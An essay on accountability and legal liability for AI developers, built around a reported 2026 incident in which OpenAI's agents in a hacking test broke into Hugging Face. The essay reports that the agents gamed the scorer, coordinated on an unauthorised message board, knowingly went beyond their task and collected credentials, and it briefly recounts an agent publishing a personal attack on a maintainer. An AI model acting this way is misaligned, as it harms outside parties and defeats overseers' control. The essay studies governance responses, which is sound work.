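# Accountability mechanisms for powerful AI systems and their role in building cooperation

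## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

One party is accountable to another when it must explain its conduct to that party and may face consequences if the explanation falls short. Ministers are accountable to parliaments in this way, and doctors to disciplinary tribunals. Whether the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are also accountable, and to whom, has become a practical matter as their systems have moved from answering questions to running code, changing files and publishing text. It also affects how these companies deal with one another, and how governments do, because rival firms and states have little reason to hold back on the basis of a promise that nobody can check.

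Most of the systems at issue are general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2025* page, 2025). A model is the trained program at the core of such a system. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that performs at or near the best level anyone has reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. An AI agent is a model that has been given tools, such as a browser or a set of accounts, and a task that takes many steps, and that chooses the steps itself. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents, which can pursue an open-ended goal for a long time with very little human intervention, with older AI systems, which carried out set tasks within set limits.

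### Actor and forum

In politics, people often use "accountable" to mean little more than "well run". Mark Bovens compared the word in this loose use to a dustbin of good intentions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, and proposed a narrower definition. Under this definition, an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question it and judge its answers, and it may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior, an audit office or a journalist, and the duty to explain can be legal or informal.

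Scholars have disagreed about the last element. Some would say that reporting, questioning and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. But Bovens prefers the softer word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish and still obtain redress for people. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

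*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same requirement to AI and adds a further stage, in which the system itself changes as a result of the judgement. It also describes a much narrower view, held by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, that accountability includes sanctions only for refusing to answer or answering badly. On that view, a regulator already holds a developer to account if it can fine the developer for withholding documents, even if it can do nothing about what the documents reveal. That standard seems too lenient if the aim is to protect people from the next failure.

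### A deleted database

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that organizes its customers' cloud storage. The agent mistakes a wholesaler's order database for an old copy and deletes it, along with the backups. If the company is fully accountable to the wholesaler, it has to explain what the agent did and why it had the power to do it, and answer the wholesaler's questions. An arbitrator finds that the company should have required a person's approval before any deletion, and the company pays for the loss and changes the product.

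Any one of these elements can be missing while the others are present. If nobody can find out whose agent it was, the wholesaler has no one to send its complaint to. If everyone knows the company but no contract, court or agency gives the wholesaler a forum, the company may publish an account of the night's events, but it owes nothing more. A company with no duty to explain can keep quiet. If it must issue a statement but take no questions, it will choose the facts, and it will probably leave out the engineer's warning from the month before. If an arbitrator hears everything but has no power to reach a finding, the two sides are left with only a transcript. And if the company loses no money, customers or reputation because of the finding, it has little reason to build the approval step.

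*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, divides the relation slightly differently and treats the standards of judgement as a separate element. The database case supports this separation, because the arbitrator has no standard for judging the company if no contract, law or industry custom settles whether an agent may delete data without asking. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) argues that accountability is mainly a way to check whether people comply with standards they have already settled, and cannot determine which standards they should adopt. Lechterman does allow that, before standards are settled, demands for an account can expose egregious wrongdoing and may help standards to develop.

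### Responsibility, liability, transparency and safety

In June 1996, a software routine on the first Ariane 5 rocket crashed 37 seconds into the flight when it tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) uses the accident to distinguish responsibility from liability, which people often confuse. Responsibility connects someone to an outcome because they caused it, were at fault for it or had a duty concerning it. Programmers, designers, testers and managers at Ariane could all have caught the error, and the inquiry board spread responsibility across their functions. Liability is a debt to whoever suffered the harm. The European Space Agency had to bear about $370 million in direct losses, even though it was hard to say which of its people should answer for the mistake.

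Accountability is distinct from both responsibility and liability. A judge is responsible for instructing the jury, in the sense of having a duty to do it, but does not necessarily answer to any particular body for doing so. Conversely, Lechterman cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for what their subordinate, pet or machine has done, even if they were not responsible for it. Other philosophers make responsibility a precondition of accountability. Nissenbaum's usage is more useful for AI, since a developer may have to answer for an act that no one in the company chose. A company can also meet its liability without being accountable. The storage company, for example, might pay the wholesaler in full under a confidential settlement without explaining anything.

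Transparency, the practice of making information available, is a means to accountability. Bovens points out that it gives forums material but does not oblige any particular forum to look at it. Sometimes the material does not even inform. Lechterman reports that when Reddit released code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery, where anyone can understand the rule but a dishonest operator can run the draw a million times in private and announce the result it likes best. Kun notes that disclosure can also conflict with safety, privacy and intellectual property. For these reasons, a forum with confidential access, such as an auditor, will often learn more than the public could from a release of code.

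Safety concerns the harm a system is likely to do in the setting where it runs. A hobbyist's program may be safe even though its author answers to nobody, and a developer may answer fully to a regulator for a system that later causes a disaster. Accountability can still improve safety because, as Bovens observes, actors who expect a bad verdict often adjust their policies beforehand.

### When the conduct is a machine's

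An AI system cannot go to prison, pay a fine or feel remorse. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed 27 AI professionals, one of whom compared it to a dog whose owner is sued when it bites someone. Kroll similarly holds that a person or an organisation must answer for the machine, even though the records are about the machine itself.

Some philosophers disagree. Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) asks what an agent would need in order to give accounts to other agents and demand accounts from them. An agent that reports accurately on its own actions would make a forum's questions easier to answer. But modifying a faulty agent looks more like repair than punishment, and if the company behind it faces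 no consequences, the company is under no pressure to do better.

Agents also make it harder to find the party that should answer for their conduct. One agent can start others, and the software may combine a model from one company with plug-ins from several authors, all under a licence that disclaims liability. Nguyen and colleagues examine a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts on several sites under an identity that could pass for human, and for more than a week nobody could identify its operator. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. In Bovens's terms, the public was ready to ask about the conduct, but there was no identified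 actor to explain it.

From this and a review of 15 papers, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". That phrase overstates their argument. By their own account, accountability is impossible only while the arrangement lasts, and a rule that tied every agent to a named operator would change the arrangement.

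### The parties

The database case can illustrate the role of each party in these disputes. The developer trained the model. The deployer puts it to use and may be a different company, as the storage firm could well have rented its model from a frontier developer. The user is whoever gave the instruction, perhaps a clerk at the wholesaler who asked the agent to free up space. A shopkeeper whose order vanished with the database is an injured third party, who has no contract with the developer or the deployer. An auditor is a qualified outsider who checks a company's claims against evidence that the public cannot see. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over the company. A foreign government may care a great deal about what the developer builds but usually has no such powers.

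These roles can change. The storage firm can demand an account from the developer and later owe one to the wholesaler. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, read Bovens's framework as four questions to settle case by case: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A party that did not directly cause the harm may be accountable because it has the money to pay or the knowledge to explain. Cooper and colleagues also argue that being harmed by someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to earn a place in the forum.

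In practice, people who are harmed often have no such place. Lechterman cites the World Bank, which political scientists have found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly accountable to the people its decisions affect. An AI developer could likewise report scrupulously to its investors and largest customers every quarter while the shopkeeper has nobody to ask. We therefore learn little from hearing that a company is "accountable" unless we also know to whom.

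Accountability relations also differ in how much power the forum has over the actor. Bovens calls accountability vertical when the forum has formal power over the actor, as a regulator does. He calls it diagonal when the forum has few powers of its own and relies on reporting to a body that has them, as many auditors and inspectors do. Horizontal accountability includes the case of equals who answer to each other. Competing developers and governments are in that position, since none can simply order a peer to explain itself.

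### Promises that a rival can check

The idea that accountability could help competing AI developers cooperate dates, in its present form, from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report with 59 authors, several of them at OpenAI. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether the organisations followed them. The report lists questions this raises for a user, a regulator and an academic, and then one for a developer: can it verify that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage?

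Careful testing takes time, and a competitor can use that time to get ahead. A developer might be willing to test for three more months if its rival did the same, but it has to decide without knowing what the rival will do. It learns almost nothing from the rival's promise, because promises are easy to make and a dishonest rival would make the same one as an honest rival. Evidence helps if a dishonest rival would find it hard to produce. Brundage and colleagues credit the worry about a "race to the bottom" on safety to earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues. Their own contribution was to focus on checking claims and to collect methods for doing so.

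*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a statement precise enough to be false, which evidence and argument can support or undermine. Mathematical proof is not required. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" comes close to meeting the test, while a promise to act in line with society's interests is far too vague as it stands. The paper describes ten mechanisms for supplying evidence about such claims.

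| Kind | Mechanism | What it offers to someone checking a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | A judgement from independent people with access to private material |
| Institutional | Red-team exercises | Findings from people who attack the system on purpose |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Reports of flaws from outsiders, who earn a reward for them |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | Knowledge of how systems have failed elsewhere |
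| Software | Audit trails | A record of how a system came about and how it ran |
| Software | Interpretability | Some insight into why a system behaves as it does |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Technical backing for promises about personal data |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Stronger evidence for claims about privacy and security |
| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | A detailed figure for the computing power behind a project |
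| Hardware | Computing support for academia | The means for university researchers to test what companies say |

Brundage and colleagues write that verifiable claims "may be needed" for cooperation, which is weaker than saying that such claims produce it, and they concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all. A developer that prefers winning to mutual restraint will not change its mind because its rival has proved honest. In its summary of the report, OpenAI committed to look at adopting "several of these mechanisms in the future", but it did not name the mechanisms or give a date, so the commitment would be hard to verify.

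A competitor or a foreign government can rely on a developer's promise only if several conditions are met. Someone must answer for the system, and there must be records of what it did. Failures must come to light even when the company would prefer that they did not. Outsiders must be able to check the company's claims, and false claims must have consequences. If any of these conditions is missing, others have to take the developer's word.

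## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

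Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but joined it anyway.

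The known harm was modest. Hugging Face had an expensive clean-up, and the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test, according to an account reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The incident is still a good test of the law because it is not at all clear who is liable, even though the facts are unusually clear.

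### Why blame is hard to place

Many people contributed to the break-in. Researchers at OpenAI trained the models in a way that rewarded some probing of networks. Other staff chose the test and turned off the safeguards. The test's designers had included impossible tasks without realising it. A supplier's software had a flaw that nobody knew about, Hugging Face's software had other flaws, and some of Hugging Face's users had left their credentials on the open internet.

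In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum used the term "many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people contribute to a harm. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Bad code, missing hardware safety locks, weak testing and a poor response to hospitals' complaints all played a part, so everyone involved could blame someone else. Nissenbaum thought people had become too quick to give up on finding who was to blame. She recommended clearer standards of care for software and strict liability for its producers, which would make them liable regardless of how careful they had been.

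Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) deals with harm that occurs although nobody has done anything wrong, unlike the problem of many hands, where several people may each have done something wrong. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control its behaviour. When a machine learns, its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its code, so its makers lose some of that control. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to blame them for what they could not have predicted. He also argued that the machine cannot take the blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

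The Hugging Face incident only partly fits this argument. Nobody predicted the route the agents took, but OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and its staff had seen agents get around network restrictions in May. Foreseeing the kind of harm is usually enough for blame. We blame the owner of a vicious dog who leaves the gate open, even though the owner cannot predict which visitor it will bite.

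People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human often takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot abruptly handed control to the pilots. At OpenAI, the person most likely to be blamed in this way is whoever was on call on 27 June. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Blaming them would be easy, but it would excuse whoever designed the test environment and decided which managers should hear about such alarms.

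Deborah Johnson replied to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, and that complex technology does not make one inevitable. This seems right for legal liability. A legislature can make a tiger's owner pay for a mauling even if the owner was not at fault, and it can do the same for the owner of an AI agent. Moral blame is harder to assign by statute, since no law can make a careful engineer guilty of harm they could not have foreseen. But the company can still owe the victims compensation and an explanation.

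Companies also use contracts to assign responsibility for harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large AI provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause may decide who pays in a dispute between a customer and its provider, but it does not bind a third party such as Hugging Face, whose claim depends on the general law.

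### Hacking law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows both prosecutions and civil suits by victims. Most of the relevant offences require a person to have intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents, but nobody at OpenAI intended them to enter its computers. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

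Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest a possible way around this. One provision covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer and "recklessly causes damage", and they argue that running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection may be reckless. But recklessness in that provision concerns only the damage, and a prosecutor must still prove that the entry was intentional.

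The same point helps answer Schneier's question about how the incident differed from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled many of the machines it reached. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a closed test.

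The law professor Ryan Calo also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says that the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. Criminal lawyers usually use a looser definition, under which a person is reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and ignore it. Under that definition, what OpenAI's staff knew in early July would matter a great deal. The evidence is in the company's messages and alert logs, which prosecutors can subpoena, but a private victim generally has to sue first to get them.

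Whether OpenAI "accessed" Hugging Face at all is also uncertain. On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court reasoned that only a person can access a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and that the assistant's traffic went through the user's own machine. It also wrote that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", in a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026).

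This ruling probably gives OpenAI little help. In July, OpenAI set the task and launched the agents itself, with no customer in between. The court also left room for liability where an agent has more autonomy or communicates more directly with the target's servers. And if software cannot access a computer in the legal sense, then either OpenAI accessed Hugging Face or nobody did, and a judge may be reluctant to conclude that nobody did after a break-in on this scale.

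### The private suit and California's AB 316

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The suit relies on California's hacking statute, which also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission causes another person or thing to access a computer. That wording is a better fit than the federal statute's for a company whose software accessed the computer.

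Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code to block the defense that the agents acted by themselves. The legislature passed this section as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

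AB 316 removes only one defence and creates no new duty. The defendant can still raise any other defence and present evidence on what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how far others were at fault. OpenAI may not argue that it owes nothing because the agents acted alone, but it may argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that Hugging Face's own security flaws contributed. A claim under the hacking statute would also still require proof of the knowledge specified in that statute.

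LASST says that OpenAI had this knowledge, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance. The problem of many hands arises here because a court may have to decide whether the company knew something that only some of its employees knew. In a 1987 case about unreported cash transactions at the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of doing so, especially where a claim requires dishonest intent.

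LASST must also show that the break-in injured LASST. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* adds that the group is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law lets a private plaintiff seek a court order but not damages. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision gives this theory of injury some support. The court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association had spent staff time responding to the insurer's policy. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

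### Liability for an employee's wrongs

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the case would be much simpler. Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. The victim has to prove that the employee committed a wrong and that the wrong was sufficiently connected with the job.

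Vicarious liability does not apply to AI agents under current law. Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties to others. The agent therefore cannot commit a legal wrong for which the company would be liable.

A legislature could change this by treating the agent's conduct as if it were a human's. Courts would then have to decide what counts as the agent's job. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, illustrates the distinction with a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if he breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Weil likens the July agents to the bouncer working the door, because they were pursuing the test score OpenAI had told them to pursue.

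Weil made that comparison within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, and it fits less well with what came out in August. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. These agents look more like a bouncer who has left the door to help a colleague with a burglary that the colleague thinks will please the manager. To separate the two kinds of conduct, a court would have to go through the transcripts of hundreds of agents, which OpenAI holds.

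### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require intent. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. To decide what is reasonable, American judges sometimes use a formula from an opinion that Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

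B < P × L

Suppose a week's pause in the ExploitGym runs would have cost OpenAI $2 million, and a break-in would have caused $50 million of damage. If the chance of a break-in was 1 in 20, the expected loss was $2.5 million and OpenAI should have paused. If the chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss was $500,000 and it was reasonable to carry on. These figures are invented, but any real case would also depend on how likely a break-in should have seemed to OpenAI at the time.

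In July, Weil expected Hugging Face to find this difficult. Its best argument would be that OpenAI should not have weakened the safeguards, but a company can hardly measure a model's full hacking ability with the safeguards on. A plaintiff now has better evidence from the technical report. Agents gained forbidden internet access on 26 May, and a team noticed at about that time. The alarm followed on 27 June. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before agents got out again. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

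Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable company does not restart a hacking test two days after discovering that the agents being tested have taken over part of its network. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the vulnerability it knew about, and that the agents then found another that even the software's maker did not know about. A jury could reasonably side with either. But Hugging Face's claim looks much stronger than it did in July, and Weil's remark that OpenAI's precautions "were not obviously careless" is now harder to defend.

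In negligence cases, courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade because of a gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone there. Much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time, and a court would have to decide whether an intruder who copies data and credentials has damaged anything.

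Most of what outsiders know about the warnings comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. A plaintiff can force a defendant to hand over documents, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not sue for the time being. Delangue had asked OpenAI for every execution trace from the agents and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

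### Product liability

Manufacturers are often liable for injuries from defective products even if the victim cannot point to a careless employee. In the United States, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm. It was long unclear whether software counted as a product, and plaintiffs are now testing this in court. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including by endorsing suicidal thoughts (The National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would settle the question by classifying AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans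 to Bring Liability Claims*).

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market from 9 December 2026. Because the manufacturer holds the evidence, the directive lets a court order the defendant to disclose what it has once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The European Commission had also proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

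These rules would do little for Hugging Face. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. Product law also deals with what a company supplies to others, whereas the harm in July originated in the laboratory, and most of it was done by a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A European whose deployed AI assistant deletes their family photographs is in a much better position to claim.

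### Weil's case for strict liability

American law holds people liable for the harm caused by a few activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, however careful they are. The plaintiff must still prove that the activity belongs in this category and that its characteristic danger caused the harm. Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category too.

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to establish what reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model consists of, which nobody knows. Even the developers cannot currently verify that a model is aligned (that it has the goals they intended). OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face even though the company had a written specification that forbade such conduct, had trained the models to follow it, and had tightly restricted network access in the test environment. Weil takes this to be the mark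 of an activity that stays dangerous even when people take reasonable care.

Steven Shavell gave a further economic reason to favour strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to count them when deciding how much of an activity to carry on. Suppose each run of a test is worth $1 million to a developer but, even after every reasonable precaution, imposes an expected loss of $1.5 million on outsiders. The developer would keep running the test under negligence, but strict liability would make it pay for the losses, so it would stop or find a safer method.

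Having to pay compensation cannot deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for. Weil therefore wants frontier developers to carry liability insurance, starting when they use a model internally or even earlier. For risks too large to insure, he suggests punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award them in cases of modest harm and base the amount on the uninsurable risk that the same conduct created.

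For example, a practice might have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small break-in that costs $10 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. If the developer and its insurers could pay only $50 billion for the catastrophe, the expected harm that nobody would pay for is $950 billion divided by 10,000, or $95 million. Since the small break-in happens only one time in ten, a court would have to add $950 million to the damages for each one to make the developer bear that cost.

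The proposal also departs far from current law. The punitive award in this example is 95 times the victim's loss, but the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. To set the award, a court would need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, on which experts differ enormously.

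Strict liability might not help Hugging Face either. The American Law Institute's most recent restatement of the law, which is influential with judges, limits it to activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training frontier models may meet the first condition, since few companies do it. But Hugging Face mainly lost employee time and the secrecy of its data, which differ from the physical harm that explosives and tigers cause to people and buildings.

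### The case against

Insurers set premiums from past losses and rely on claims not all arriving at once. AI has a short loss history, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. If nobody will sell the insurance, requiring it amounts to a ban. Nuclear power faced a similar problem, and in 1957 Congress responded with a law that combined compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. A cap would make AI easier to insure but would weaken the incentive Weil is trying to create.

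Strict liability could also discourage the tests that reveal dangerous abilities, because developers would have to pay for every accident in testing. OpenAI paid for the ExploitGym runs, but others also benefited by learning what such models could do. This worry is serious if the rule covers only testing. If it also covers harm after release, as Weil intends, a developer that skips the test may have to pay more later. A negligence rule can discourage testing too, because each worrying result becomes evidence that the company knew of the danger.

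Small developers are a harder case. A frontier company can absorb a judgment of several hundred million dollars that would bankrupt a start-up, and a compulsory insurance premium would also burden the start-up more. But exempting small companies would exempt those least able to compensate victims, and a dangerous model is no safer because a small company built it. Weil's proposal concerns frontier AI, which limits the problem as long as only rich companies can build it.

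The strongest objection is that ordinary negligence law can adapt. Bryan Choi argued in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that the law should look at the conduct of the people who build AI systems, as negligence does, unlike strict liability. Courts also don't have to wait for the industry to agree on a standard. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them at the time. Novelty also becomes a weaker defence over time. Calo told The Straits Times that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard" to prove now that such incidents have begun to happen.

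The Hugging Face case supports this objection, because the warnings between May and July are the kind of evidence courts use to decide whether a developer was negligent. Without OpenAI's technical report, however, a plaintiff would have had little evidence beyond the break-in and the company's admission that it had reduced the safeguards. Negligence works well when a court can find out what the developer knew, and the case for strict liability is strongest when the court cannot or when a careful developer was taken by surprise.

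### What legislators propose

Bills in Rhode Island and New York follow Weil's principle. If an AI system does something a human would be liable for, and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was careless, the developer pays even if it was careful.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would tie liability more closely to fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop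 either one.

The bill would remove the largest obstacle to a hacking claim over the July incident, the need to prove that OpenAI intended the entry. OpenAI had reason to know that its agents could hack because it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute would then be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, as in a negligence claim, but with prison as a possible outcome. In early November the bill was still a proposal, according to Dickinson Wright, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

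Under any of these rules, the victim needs to know whom to sue. California brought its own case against OpenAI on 16 November. Lopez (2026) observes in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that the state had no difficulty identifying the defendant because the agents had a known owner. But until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's investigators could not tell whose model was behind the attack, even after reconstructing more than 17,000 events from it.

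## What records make an AI system's conduct traceable

By 16 July 2026, Hugging Face staff had worked out the order of events in the break-in, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. But according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that day, the company could not tell whether someone had tricked a commercial model past its safeguards or had used a model that anybody can download.

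Hugging Face recovered this unusually rich evidence from the logs of a workspace where the agents had run code, according to a later timeline that Schneier reproduces. Reading the more than 17,000 entries by hand would have taken days, so the company had AI models do it in hours. It tried commercial models first, but the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

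The two companies had to compare records to identify the agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Nobody had designed these clues to identify an agent.

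An investigator has to find out what happened, which system did it and who authorised it. Hugging Face's logs showed what happened but not which system did it or who authorised it, because the instructions behind the attack were on OpenAI's computers. Records should also show what a permission covered, as well as who gave it. OpenAI's staff had authorised a test of hacking ability, but not a break-in at another company.

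### Records from training to action

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training and compute records | Which data and how much computing power went into a model, and which earlier model it came from | How the model behaves |
| Test results | What the developer knew about the model's abilities and faults, and when | How the model behaves in conditions that nobody tested |
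| Release decisions | Who approved the model for use, on what evidence and with what conditions | Whether the approver read the evidence |
| System configuration | Which model version, instructions, tools and safeguards were in place at a given time | What the agent did with them |
| Agent action logs | Which steps the agent took, when, and through which accounts | Whether anyone had agreed to them |
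| Human approvals | Which person agreed to which action | Whether that person understood the request |

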